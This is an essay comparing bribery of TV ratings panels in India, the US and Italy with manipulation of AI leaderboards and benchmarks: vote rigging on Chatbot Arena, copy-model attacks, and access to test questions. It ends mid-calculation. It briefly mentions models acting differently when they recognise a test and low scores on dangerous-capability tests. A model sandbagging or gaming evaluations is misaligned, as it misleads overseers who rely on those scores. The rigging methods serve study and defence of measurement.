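# Audience Measurement Scandals and the Protection of AI Benchmarks and Usage Metrics

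## How viewing and AI performance are turned into scores

Audience measurement means estimating how many people watch a television programme, listen to a radio station or visit a website. Broadcasters and publishers use these estimates to price advertising. Commercial ratings began in the United States in 1930, when Archibald Crossley's interviewers telephoned households and asked what they had heard on the radio the day before. Most television ratings now come from electronic meters in a sample of homes. Broadcasters, website owners and fraudsters have all manipulated audience figures.

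Benchmarks, leaderboards and usage metrics serve a similar purpose in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A leaderboard ranks models publicly by benchmark score or users' votes. A usage metric measures how much people use an AI product, for example by counting active users or downloads. Like a rating, each of these figures is produced by a series of steps, and anyone who wants to change the figure has to interfere with one of them.

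### From a living room to a rating

Cinemas can count tickets and newspapers can count copies, but broadcasting leaves no such record of purchase. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) counts this among the main reasons radio and television came to depend on surveys. India's system is a convenient example because its operator, the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC India), has published the steps in detail. Associations of broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies founded BARC India. Suppose a mother and her son in an Indian city watch a drama from nine until ten in the evening.

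Before it measures any viewing, BARC India takes the number of households from the national census and sends interviewers to about 300,000 homes to find out who owns a television and what sort of household it is. From these homes it picks a panel, whose viewing it records and projects to the whole population. The panel had 44,000 homes in 2018, according to BARC India's *Description of Methodology* (2018). A tablet gives fieldworkers a cluster of homes that match on traits such as state, size of town and social class, so they do not choose whom to approach. They work through the cluster until one household agrees. Any homes they have not tried then return to the pool, and those that refused are removed from the database.

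At nine o'clock, equipment at the broadcaster adds an inaudible code, called an audio watermark, to the sound of the drama. The code identifies the channel and the time. In the panel home, a people meter, which records what is on the television and who is watching, picks up the code from the set's audio. The meter can't detect who is in the room, so mother and son each have a button on a handset that they are supposed to press when they start watching.

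The meter sends its log over the mobile network to a server, where software converts seconds of viewing into whole clock minutes. Under the 2018 rules, each minute goes to only one channel. If the set shows the drama for thirty-one seconds and a cricket match for twenty-nine, the drama gets the full minute. If the son presses his button late, the software credits him from the moment the set came on. A channel without a watermark does not register, and the system treats the set as off.

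BARC India's *Data Processing and Validation Processes* (2022) describes the next step, cleaning the data. Software removes viewing that it attributes to a landing page, the channel that appears automatically when someone switches on a set-top box. It also removes sessions of implausible length and caps a person's or channel's figures when they differ too much from past or comparable viewing.

What remains is still a record of the panel, not of India. BARC India divides the panel into 72 cells and adjusts the weight of each person until the make-up of the sample matches that of the population. In its worked example, from 26 September 2025, one man aged 41 to 50 stands for 2,970 people and one woman aged 22 to 30 for 8,334. The example covers a single consumer class in the big-city market of Maharashtra and Goa, 4,852,260 people in all. Their weighted viewing of all channels that day came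 to 810,924,347 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so:

- average audience in any minute = 810,924,347 / 1,440 ≈ 563,142 people
- rating = 563,142 / 4,852,260 ≈ 11.61%

A rating is the estimated percentage of a population watching a programme or channel. Indians often call it a TRP, for television rating point. For the drama, the software would count only minutes spent on that channel between nine and ten, and divide by 60 instead of 1,440. Share is the percentage of people watching television at that time who are watching the programme. If 12% of the population has a set on and 3% is watching the drama, the drama has a rating of 3 and a share of 25%.

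In 2018 subscribers received the results every Thursday, but at present they receive none. *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Indian government ordered BARC India to stop publishing until it renews its licence under a new policy. Weekly ratings were still missing in late November, according to *ബാർക്ക് ടി.ആർ.പി പ്രതിസന്ധി* (Madhyamam, 2026).

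### How much of a rating is luck

A different draw of 44,000 homes would have given a somewhat different rating. For a simple random sample of n homes and a true rating r, the standard error is

√( r(1 − r) / n )

which BARC India's *Variability and Confidence Intervals of Television Audience Estimates* (2021) gives with the warning that its own layered sample needs heavier methods. As an approximation it is good enough to show the problem of the small channel. Take a channel with a rating of 0.05%, so r = 0.0005, in a panel of 44,000. The expected number of panel homes watching is 44,000 × 0.0005 = 22. The standard deviation of that number is √(22 × 0.9995), or about 4.7 homes. In nineteen draws out of twenty the count would fall somewhere between 13 and 31, and the published rating between roughly 0.03% and 0.07%, while the real audience stayed exactly the same.

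For a channel with a 10% rating, the same calculation gives 4,400 homes and a standard deviation of 63, which is 1.4% of the audience, compared with 21% for the small channel. The relative error is larger for narrow target groups. In one BARC India illustration, a channel has a 0.27% rating among better-off men in Assam between 7 and 8 p.m., with a margin of error of 0.29 points.

Five more homes would raise the small channel's rating by 23%, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the increase came from luck, a good episode or a bribe.

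### Why the number becomes a target

Buyers and sellers of advertising need a single measurement that both sides accept, which the trade calls the currency. A measurement becomes the currency more because both sides agree to use it than because it is accurate. India's new policy allows several ratings agencies. Media buyers told Business Standard (*India may get multiple TV ratings agencies*, 2026) that two agencies could follow the same rules and still report different audiences for the same programme, for instance because one uses panel meters and the other uses set-top-box data. The same advertising campaign would then be large by one agency's figures and noticeably smaller by the other's.

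Large sums of money depend on ratings. Indian broadcasters took in Rs 45,000 crore in 2019 (a crore is ten million), including Rs 32,000 crore from advertising, according to *Recommendations on Review of Television Audience Measurement and Rating System in India* (2020) by TRAI, the country's broadcasting regulator. That is about Rs 7.3 million of advertising a year for each of the 44,000 homes in the panel. The division is crude, since advertisers look at more than ratings, but it gives a rough idea of what influence over a single home might be worth. In the American industry that Beville described, ratings also governed performers' pay, executives' bonuses and the sale price of stations.

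Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide to what it stood for once people are rewarded for it and work to raise it. Some ways of raising a rating are legitimate, such as making a better drama, but the rating rises in the same way whether or not the broadcaster's method is legitimate.

### Error without cheating

A rating can be wrong without anyone cheating. In 1968 the research firm C. E. Hooper ran a telephone survey in New York, asking people what they were watching when the phone rang and then whether they would accept a meter. One station had a rating of 11.5 in the full sample and 18.3 among people willing to take a meter. In the city's two actual meter panels, the same station had ratings of 16.1 (Nielsen) and 14.5 (Arbitron). Five of the six stations had higher ratings among the willing than in the full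 sample, one had a lower rating, and the order of the stations changed considerably.

This account comes from Harvey's *What Do We Know About Today's TV Ratings Currency?* and calls for some caution, because Hooper had a commercial interest in the outcome and Harvey was retelling the study decades later. Telephone surveys also had faults. Beville cites a test in which longer ringing, a second call and some other adjustments raised the measured proportion of homes watching television from 52.4% to 56.8%. But the 11.5 and 18.3 figures came from the same phone calls, so a fault in the calling method would not easily explain the gap between them. Hooper's explanation, that people who agree to have a meter have different tastes, is more likely.

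The size of this bias is easy to write down. Let a fraction c of the public accept a meter, and let the station's rating be a among those who accept and f among those who refuse. The true rating is ca + (1 − c)f, a panel made up of accepters gives a, and the error is

(1 − c)(a − f).

A bigger panel reduces random error but not the bias caused by refusals. If half of the New Yorkers had agreed, for example, a rating of 11.5 overall and 18.3 among those who agreed would imply only 4.7 among those who refused. Weighting helps only to the extent that the two groups differ in traits the ratings company knows about. BARC India replaces a home that refuses with one from the same cluster, which matches it on class and place but not on willingness to take part. Nielsen also has to find substitutes, and NORC's *Helping Nielsen Modernize Its Media Measurement Strategic Sample Design* recommends giving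 every substitute a known probability of selection. This is sound practice, but it doesn't show what the people who refused watch.

Handsets add further error because people forget to use them. Harvey cites a Nielsen study in which 8% of viewers on average did not log in. The population figures used to set the weights also go out of date. Barb, the British ratings body, interviews 1,000 households a week to keep its panel's profile current, whereas BARC India skipped its 2019 survey on the industry's advice and in 2020 was still relying on estimates from 2018.

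Honest errors like these can put someone out of business, and they are hard to tell from unfairness. When Arbitron replaced paper diaries with a portable meter for American radio, measured listening to many stations with Black and Hispanic audiences fell sharply. Station owners said the sample had too few young people and too few homes with only a mobile phone. Arbitron answered that the meter was more accurate. *Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith, 2011) recounts in its preface that the two sides settled in 2010, with Arbitron agreeing to use larger samples and include more mobile-only homes. Nobody had alleged bribery, and the settlement did not establish whether the diaries or the meter had measured past listening correctly.

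### From a model to a place on a leaderboard

Suppose a company wants a place for its new model on a programming leaderboard. The benchmark contains, say, 500 faults from real software projects, each with automatic tests that fail until somebody repairs the fault. The software that runs the benchmark, called a harness, gives the model its tasks, tools and limits on time or text, and collects its answers. Its role is roughly that of the people meter, but it also affects what it records, because the same model will often solve more with better tools or a longer time limit.

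A scorer then marks each answer. For programming, it runs tests on the code; for multiple-choice questions, it compares the answer with a key; for essays or advice, the scorer is often another AI model with a marking guide. Somebody must also decide what counts as a success. A model that solves a task half the time has about a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts, so a single-attempt score and a best-of-four score are different quantities, much as a second of viewing differs from a clock minute. Finally, the benchmark's operator averages the results, so a model that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%.

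The sampling formula also applies here. With r = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead over a rival may be luck. Comparing the two models task by task usually narrows the error somewhat. The formula assumes that the 500 tasks are a random draw from all the tasks of interest, but they almost never are. Benchmark developers collect tasks that they can find and mark automatically, so work that is hard to mark is left out, just as people who refuse meters are missing from a panel.

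Other leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and made the method popular, a user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score s for each AI model, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

If model A leads model B by 100 points, it should win about 64% of their pairings. The voters are volunteers who choose their own questions, so the error that refusals cause in audience samples applies here too. If people who like to vote prefer long or flattering answers more than other users do, more votes from the same sort of people will not correct the ranking.

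Developers publish these scores in their launch announcements. Customers use them to choose a model, investors to judge a company, and researchers to judge how fast the field is moving. Safety teams and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what precautions a model needs, and on those tests developers may have an incentive to score low. AI also has no equivalent of advertising's "currency", a measure that binds buyer and seller, so a developer can promote the tests on which its model does well.

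### The parts that can be corrupted

Television and AI differ in who controls the behaviour being measured. A broadcaster profits from what strangers in panel homes choose to watch, and has to find those homes before it can influence them. An AI developer builds and trains the model being tested. The model may also act differently when it recognises a test, even if no one has instructed it to. Otherwise the two measurement processes have the same parts, and each part can be manipulated in its own way.

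| Part | In audience measurement | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Which homes are in the panel, and who knows their addresses | Which tasks are in the benchmark, who has seen them, and who votes |
| Counting rule | What earns a minute, a view or a visit | What counts as solved, how many attempts, which results a developer publishes |
| Behaviour measured | What panel members watch and which buttons they press | What the model does during the test |
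| Population counted | Whether the viewers or visitors are real people | Whether the users behind a usage metric are real people |
| Processing | Cleaning, capping and weighting | Removing faulty tasks, filtering votes, averaging |
| Audit | Who checks the panel and the rules, and who pays for the check | Who can rerun the test and read the model's full record of work |

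## Bribed panel homes and rigged leaderboard votes

Panel tampering means influencing what panel homes watch or report, usually by paying them. The meter and software still work as designed, so every later step treats the bought viewing like any other. In its 2020 recommendations, TRAI called tampering a "legacy issue" for Indian ratings and counted it among the unsolved problems.

### Finding and paying the homes

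A ratings company keeps the addresses of its panel homes secret, but someone has to install the meters and stay in touch with the families. In Mumbai, BARC India contracted this work to Hansa Research Group, whose "relationship managers" dealt with the homes. *Republic TV vs Times Now* (Sodhi, 2022) examines a chargesheet about the Mumbai panel, the document in which Indian investigators set out their accusations for a court. According to the investigators, the panel had 1,800 homes and Hansa had 25 relationship managers there, an average of about 72 homes each. A channel that can't reach one of these managers may be able to buy a leaked list of addresses.

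The investigators, from India's anti-money-laundering agency, the Enforcement Directorate, described the managers as poorly paid and therefore easy to recruit. They said the managers picked people without much education and offered them sums that were small compared with what a channel could earn. Intermediaries handled the money, which made it hard to trace a bribe to a channel's owner.

The family then has to keep the television on a named channel for an agreed time and press the right buttons, but nobody has to watch.

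### How many homes it takes

Suppose a panel has n homes of equal weight and a channel has a rating of r. In an average minute, rn homes have the channel on. Someone now bribes k homes, which until then watched the channel about as much as other homes did, and they start to keep it on for a share t of the time. Their contribution changes from kr to kt, and the new rating is

(rn − kr + kt) / n = r + (k/n)(t − r).

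The small channel with a 0.05% rating is on in 22 of the 44,000 homes in an average minute. Eleven bribed homes would raise its rating by half if they kept it on for the whole period that the rating covers (t = 1). A channel with a 10% rating would need 2,444 bribed homes for the same relative gain, so bribery is worthwhile mainly for small channels.

Two hours is a twelfth of the day, so it would take 133 homes watching that long each day to raise the small channel's all-day rating by half. But advertisers often buy particular slots, and if all the homes tune in during the same two hours, eleven are again enough to raise the rating for that slot by half. Weighting can reduce the number further. In BARC India's worked example, one young woman represented 2.8 times as many people as one middle-aged man, so a briber who knew the weights would look for homes like hers.

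City ratings are even easier to manipulate. Among Mumbai's 1,800 panel homes, five bribed homes would raise a channel's rating from 0.05% to about 0.33% while they had it on.

In 2020 TRAI recommended that BARC India enlarge its panel to 60,000 homes by the end of that year and to 100,000 by the end of 2022. It expected a larger sample to make tampering "an arduous exercise". The formula gives little support for this, because the number of homes that must be bribed grows only in proportion to the panel, from 15 at 60,000 to 25 at 100,000 and 30 at 120,000. The Mumbai police later alleged that homes were paid Rs 200 to 400 a month. At Rs 400 each, eleven homes would cost Rs 4,400 a month and thirty would cost Rs 12,000, a difference too small to matter to a broadcaster. Thirty homes is also less than half the number that an average relationship manager in Mumbai looked after.

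A larger panel makes tampering easier to detect. In a panel of 44,000 homes, a rise from 22 to 33 homes is about 2.3 standard deviations of normal sampling variation. In a panel of 120,000, the same relative rise, from 60 to 90, is 3.9 standard deviations, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The briber also has to involve more families, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

TRAI doubted that penalties would achieve much, since only a few homes might be involved. It also made two proposals that would probably do more. One was to replace panel homes more often. The other was to collect viewing data from set-top boxes in a far larger group of homes and have a computer pick at random which of them count. If ten million boxes reported and the computer drew 44,000, a briber would have to pay about 2,500 homes to expect eleven of them to be drawn. But some respondents to TRAI's consultation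 pointed out that the cable and satellite companies that would supply the data also run channels, and could alter it.

### The Mumbai case of 2020

On 6 October 2020 the Mumbai police registered a complaint from a manager at Hansa. The Bombay High Court summarised it in *ARG Outlier Media Private Limited vs. State of Maharashtra* (2021) as a claim that people with meters in their homes had taken bribes to raise the ratings of certain channels. Two days after the complaint was registered, the police commissioner held a press conference and accused Republic TV, a national news channel, and two smaller channels, Box Cinema and Fakt Marathi, of taking part. According to Sodhi, the police said that relationship managers had paid homes to watch these three channels, as well as Maha Movie, WOW TV and Republic's Hindi sister channel.

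The police had arrested twelve people by the time they filed the first chargesheet in November 2020. The Week reported that those arrested included Republic TV's distribution head for western India and the owners of two other channels, and that Republic and the other accused denied wrongdoing.

The police at first listed Republic's owners and managers as "suspects" rather than as accused. In March 2021 the High Court let the investigation continue but ruled that the police could not take coercive action based on that listing. It also ordered them to give 72 hours' notice before any such action against Arnab Goswami, the channel's editor-in-chief. Later that year the police named Goswami in a chargesheet, according to LiveLaw's *ED Clean Chit To Republic TV, R Bharat In TRP Scam*. They also alleged that he had colluded with a former head of BARC India to tamper with the ratings.

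The Enforcement Directorate had meanwhile opened its own case, and in September 2022 it filed a chargesheet that contradicted the police on Republic. It reported no evidence that Republic had bribed homes and no money trail leading to the channel. It had taken statements from 32 panel homes, some of which denied watching Republic, contradicting what the police had recorded. The relationship managers admitted paying homes to watch other channels but denied doing so for Republic, as Scroll's *TRP scam* also reported. BARC India's raw data also showed that the homes supposedly inflating Republic's ratings mostly had other channels on.

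The raw meter data are the strongest part of this evidence because they existed before anyone was under suspicion, and BARC India held them independently of both the channel and the police. The households' own accounts are less reliable, since people who took bribes have good reason to deny it and some households had given two different accounts. Still, this was an investigating agency's conclusion, and no court tested it at a trial.

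The agency's sixteen accused included directors of three other channels, Box Cinema, Fakt Marathi and Maha Movie, and several relationship managers. It alleged that managers had bribed homes for these channels. It also reported evidence of payments to watch India Today and News Nation, which it was still investigating. Both channels declined to comment to Sodhi. According to a Hansa executive, one relationship manager received Rs 5,000 to bribe five homes to watch India Today for two hours a day between November 2019 and May 2020.

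Times Now, Republic's rival, appeared in the chargesheet because of an older inquiry. BARC India's head of vigilance told the agency that a field investigation in July 2017 had found the channel approaching panel homes. The agency asked BARC India for video recordings of the homes but never received them, and concluded only that the matter needed a proper investigation. Times Now denied any involvement and attributed the jump in its ratings to landing pages, which it regarded as ordinary marketing.

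The police case never reached a verdict. According to the Free Press Journal, the state government reviewed the investigation after the Enforcement Directorate's report, found discrepancies, and applied in November 2023 to withdraw the prosecution of all 22 accused. Hansa, whose complaint had started the case, did not object. The prosecution told the court that most witnesses now said the police had taken their statements under threat. On 6 March 2024 the magistrate allowed the withdrawal. The prosecutor's main reasons, according to ThePrint's *Court allows Mumbai police to withdraw 'fake TRP' case*, were that witnesses contradicted one another and that nobody had come forward as a victim. According to Scroll, he also said that neither TRAI nor BARC India nor any advertiser had claimed that an offence took place.

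In a separate case that began in Uttar Pradesh, India's federal Central Bureau of Investigation found no evidence that channels had manipulated ratings at the household level, according to Newslaundry's *Fake ratings case*. The article also reported charges against another former head of BARC India, who denied them.

Two sets of investigators concluded that relationship managers had paid homes, but disagreed about which channels benefited. The outcome therefore does not show that the panel was clean, though it does show how hard bribery is to prosecute. The payments are small, probably in cash, and pass between people who would incriminate themselves by talking. Advertisers who overpay would each have to prove a loss that depends on what the rating should have been.

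### Nielsen's homes in America and India

The method is much older than BARC India. In 1966 Nielsen sued Rex Sparger, a former congressional investigator who had looked into the ratings business, for trying to influence its panel. Sparger had posted questionnaires about a Carol Channing television special to Nielsen homes and offered a small payment for answers. Families had to watch the programme to answer the questions, so he didn't need to ask them to change channels.

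In 2015 Nielsen, which by then owned Arbitron's portable radio meter, sued a radio host in Tampa, Florida, alleging that he had paid a member of its local panel to raise his show's measured audience. A single panelist can be worth paying in a local market because the panel is small enough for one person to affect the ratings, as five homes can in Mumbai.

In 2012, the Indian news broadcaster NDTV sued Nielsen in New York over TAM, the Indian ratings service that Nielsen partly owned. NDTV alleged that TAM's staff took bribes and that its owners failed to stop the corruption. The court dismissed the suit without a trial on the allegations.

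### Voting for a model

Someone who wants to influence a vote-based leaderboard can cast votes themselves, whereas someone rigging TV ratings must first find the panel homes. Users give these votes some weight. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*, and the researchers distrusted leaderboards in general but preferred vote-based ones to fixed tests.

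Anonymity is the main obstacle to rigging votes on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. The site names the two models only after the user has voted, so an attacker must first recognise a model from its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple text classifiers could do this with about 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tried. They then simulated an attack offline, using a record of about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker sent prompts, voted when it classified an answer as its target's, and otherwise abstained.

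| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model one place within the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The number depended on how close the neighbouring scores were and how many votes the model already had. The attacker had to send roughly 65 prompts for each vote because the target model appeared so rarely. Chatbot Arena's operators told the researchers that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

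Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + cost of the classifier,

where N is the number of actions and m is how many of them one account can make before it attracts suspicion. Without any defences, one account is enough, actions are almost free, and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots, so this was never the real price.

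Each defence raises one part of the attacker's cost. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and limiting each account's activity means the attacker needs more of them. A rule that ignores or discounts repeated prompts added the most cost, because the attacker then has to prepare a new prompt and classifier every time, at about $2.20. Moving from second place to first takes 45,000 prompts, which would cost $99,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but a company that spends far more on launching a model might consider it cheap. The rule also doesn't affect the easier ways a developer has of recognising its own model's answers.

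The researchers also tried to spot dishonest voters by their voting patterns. This caught attackers who voted at random on the pairs they weren't targeting, but not those who copied the public ranking on such pairs. Publishing slightly false scores exposed the copiers as well, but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone. Nothing would stop an attacker who could afford to hire many real people, a problem similar to the bribing of panel homes.

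### Votes for other models, and copies of them

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leaderboard Hacking* that an attacker can affect a target model's score without waiting for it to appear in a matchup. They start from the fact that the Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into scores, behaves much like an old election rule called the Borda count. That rule gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. A candidate can therefore gain from a contest it isn't in if a strong rival loses.

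They tested this on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Raising a model two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes. With up to 10,000, a tenth of all votes, the largest gain was 20 places, and 42% of the models could rise more than ten. A tenth of the votes is a lot to forge on a site with millions, so the smaller gains are the more realistic threat.

Adding models to a leaderboard can also change the rankings. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A, so B wins by 55 points to 45. Then someone enters a third model, C. A's 45 supporters rank the models A, C, B, and B's 55 supporters rank them B, A, C. A gets 45 points for beating B and 100 for beating C, a total of 145, while B gets 55 for each, a total of 110. A now wins, though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. In the experiments, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one target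 from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical. Attackers could also favour a model by choosing questions it was good at, such as those in a particular language. All the methods together raised a model by as many as 45 places.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the ones that most affected the ranking. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed which model ranked first. An outside voter could not do this, because it requires access to the stored votes and knowledge of all of them. But adding nine well-chosen votes also changed which model ranked first.

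Numbers this low mostly reflect a near tie between the top two models. When the researchers required a clear lead, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, changing the ranking took 13 times as many alterations on average. At one boundary in the Chatbot Arena data, between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of reversed votes rose from one to twelve, which is still very few. The ranking was sturdier in a smaller set of 3,355 human judgments from MT-Bench, a curated benchmark, where changing the leader took 46 reversals.

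An operator can at least publish how much tampering a result would survive. If model A leads model B by Δ votes in their direct contests, A stays ahead after Δ − 1 forged votes or ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 reversed ones. A lead of 101 therefore survives 100 forgeries or 50 reversals. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) develops such guarantees and applies them to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. For the first pair of models examined, the guaranteed numbers were 10% and 12% below these counts, because the guarantee covers the models' underlying win rate as well as the votes already cast.

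### Bribing a task

The same mathematics of bribing voters applies to benchmarks with an answer key if each task is treated as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. Training a model on a task's questions is then like bribing that voter to rank the model first. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) worked out how many tasks a developer would have to corrupt this way to reach the top.

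The calculation for a leaderboard that averages scores resembles the one for panel homes. If a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points across 57 subjects, it needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points in total to catch up. If training raises its scores on its weakest subjects from 40 to 100, each subject adds 60 points, so five subjects are enough.

Gordienko and colleagues compared four scoring rules on real results from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The figures below are for the median model.

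| Scoring rule | MMLU subjects to corrupt (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard tasks to corrupt (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score and does not lower scores on other tasks, so real cheating would often need more tasks. On the other hand, the median model starts far from first place, and the developers with the most to gain are already near it. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by cheating on five or fewer subjects when models are ranked by average score, compared with 5% when they are ranked by the share of rivals they beat.

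Adding copied models can change a ranking based on the share of rivals beaten. When no scores are tied, this method gives the same order as the Borda count, so its results depend on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection that had used the method, went back to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. An operator who publishes the test questions but controls which models take part has good reason to prefer the share of rivals beaten, while average scores may be safer for one who keeps the questions secret but lets anyone enter a model.

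## Leaked panel addresses and leaked test questions

Keeping panel addresses secret makes it expensive to bribe panel homes. India has roughly 200 million homes with a television, so with a panel of 44,000, about one in 4,500 has a meter. Without the addresses, a channel would have to pay about 50,000 homes to reach an average of eleven with meters. At Rs 400 per home a month, the rate the Mumbai police alleged, this would cost about Rs 2 crore a month, compared with Rs 4,400 if the channel had the addresses.

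### Who has to know

A ratings company can't hide its panel from everyone. Recruiters visit the homes, technicians install and repair the meters, and call-centre staff ring a family when its meter stops reporting or nobody presses the buttons. Analysts see what each home watches and need to know roughly where the home is to weight its data. The family also knows it is on the panel, and its neighbours may too.

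The company can at least divide up this knowledge. A technician needs the addresses in one district but not the ratings, while an analyst can work with code numbers instead of addresses. Staff who investigate suspicious viewing are harder to restrict, because they have to match odd patterns in the data to particular addresses.

A leak can be useful even without addresses. Someone who sees the ratings before publication can check whether the homes they paid affected the figures, or sell advertising before a week of low ratings becomes public. Even a list of the areas that contain meters has some value.

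### The Kerala allegations

On 13 November 2025 the Kerala Television Federation, which represents broadcasters in the south Indian state, complained to BARC India about one of its employees. According to BARC India's log of complaints, the federation accused the employee of leaking data about postal codes and unpublished ratings to the owner of a Kerala channel, and of demanding and receiving money. Ten days earlier the federation had raised more general concerns about how BARC India policed its Kerala panel, and BARC India had replied within two days by explaining its procedures.

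Two weeks later, the Malayalam-language news channel Twenty-Four made the accusation public. According to BestMediaInfo's *BARC India orders independent forensic audit in alleged Kerala TRP scam*, Twenty-Four alleged that the employee had revealed the postal codes of areas with meters so that one channel could raise its ratings. MediaNews4U's *Kerala's TRP Scandal* (2025) put the payments at nearly Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees), in a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. It also described leaked chats in which the employee sent weekly ratings before publication. One set reportedly matched the official figures exactly.

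If the chats and their dates are genuine, an exact match is strong evidence that someone leaked ratings, because nobody could guess a whole set of figures, but it is not evidence that anyone influenced a panel home. There is also reason for caution about the reported sum of Rs 100 crore. Bribing every home in the national panel of 44,000 at Rs 400 a month would cost about Rs 21 crore a year, so Rs 100 crore would cover more than four years. A channel might pay an insider far more than it pays families, but Rs 100 crore is a lot to spend on influence in one state. Transfers of this cryptocurrency leave a public record, so investigators who know the accounts involved should be able to check the amount.

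The postal codes would not have identified individual metered homes. India has about 19,000 codes, with an average of about 10,500 television homes each. Even if ten homes in a code had meters, a briber choosing a home there at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding one, only four times better than with no information. The codes would be more useful for influencing a whole neighbourhood at once.

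According to MediaNews4U, the channel attributed its sudden rise to a landing page on a cable network with about 20,000 subscribers, which the police considered implausible in a state with 8.5 million cable connections. If the meters were spread evenly, such a network would reach only about two in every thousand panel homes with cable. But a channel that knew where the meters were could have picked a small network that served many of them, though nobody has shown that this happened. In that case, the landing page could have raised the ratings, and it would be evidence against the channel rather than a defence.

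BARC India announced an independent forensic audit on 28 November, the day after the broadcast and fifteen days after the federation's complaint. BARC did not disclose who would carry out the audit, what it would cover or when it would end, according to Storyboard18's *Kerala TRP case* (2025). Republic World's *BARC TRP Scandal* (2025) reported that police had registered a case at Kalamassery station in Kochi by 2 December. Later that month, Fazal's *Centre seeks Kerala Police report on alleged TRP manipulation* (2025) reported that the national broadcasting ministry had asked the state's police chief for a preliminary report. India's 2014 guidelines for ratings agencies require them to keep panel homes secret.

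The accusation also made broadcasters elsewhere doubt their ratings. In December a channel in Assam, on the other side of the country, asked BARC India whether its market was free of tampering. An association of broadcasters in the north-east then sent a complaint that mentioned a whistleblower. BARC India replied that it had received nothing from this person and asked for a copy.

The audit had produced no public findings by February 2026, when exchange4media reported that the ministry had confirmed the investigation. A minister told Parliament that the government was still waiting for BARC India's report, according to *Barc forensic audit in TRP row awaits as Twenty-Four probe gathers pace*, and the state's police chief had not yet submitted the preliminary report the ministry had requested. In June 2026, BARC India's *Policy and Compliance Updates* listed no report on Kerala. Indian ratings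 have been suspended since July, officially for a separate reason, the renewal of BARC India's licence.

### An accidental leak in Italy

In October 2015, Nielsen, which ran the panel for the Italian ratings body Auditel, sent an email that exposed panel families' addresses to other recipients. Nobody had paid for the leak, but Auditel still stopped publishing ratings for two weeks and decided to replace the panel. Two weeks is too short to recruit thousands of families and install their meters, so Auditel probably had to resume with many of the exposed homes still in the panel.

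An accident like this is easier to repair than a secret sale because the company knows the day of the leak and which homes it exposed. It can compare those homes' viewing before and after that day, or with the viewing of homes the email did not expose, and replace the exposed homes first. After a secret sale, the company may know neither the date nor the homes, and if the seller still works there, the buyer can get the replacement addresses too.

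### Developers who have the questions

Test questions need protection for much the same reason as panel addresses, but a leaked question does more lasting damage. A channel has to keep paying a panel home, while a developer that trains a model once on a question and its answer can benefit each time the question is reused. If the question is on the public internet, other developers may also train on it unintentionally.

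Sometimes a developer has the questions because it paid for them. The research group Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems announced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. After criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back to check the results. The arrangement was like a broadcaster paying for a ratings panel, receiving most of the households' addresses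 and promising not to visit them. Some of the mathematicians had not known that they were writing problems for OpenAI.

Branford and Kraft argue that the arrangement undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Their criticism of the secrecy seems right, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Even with a promise not to train on them, a developer could compare several versions of a model on the problems and release the best one, or adjust the model's instructions and time limits until the score improved.

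Contracts and access records can establish who had the questions. To find out whether access raised the score, an evaluator can compare the model's results on the questions the developer had with its results on those it never saw. This takes more held-back questions than one might think. Suppose the developer has 250 questions, the evaluator holds back 50, and the model's true success rate is 25% on both. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

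√( 0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50 ) ≈ 0.067,

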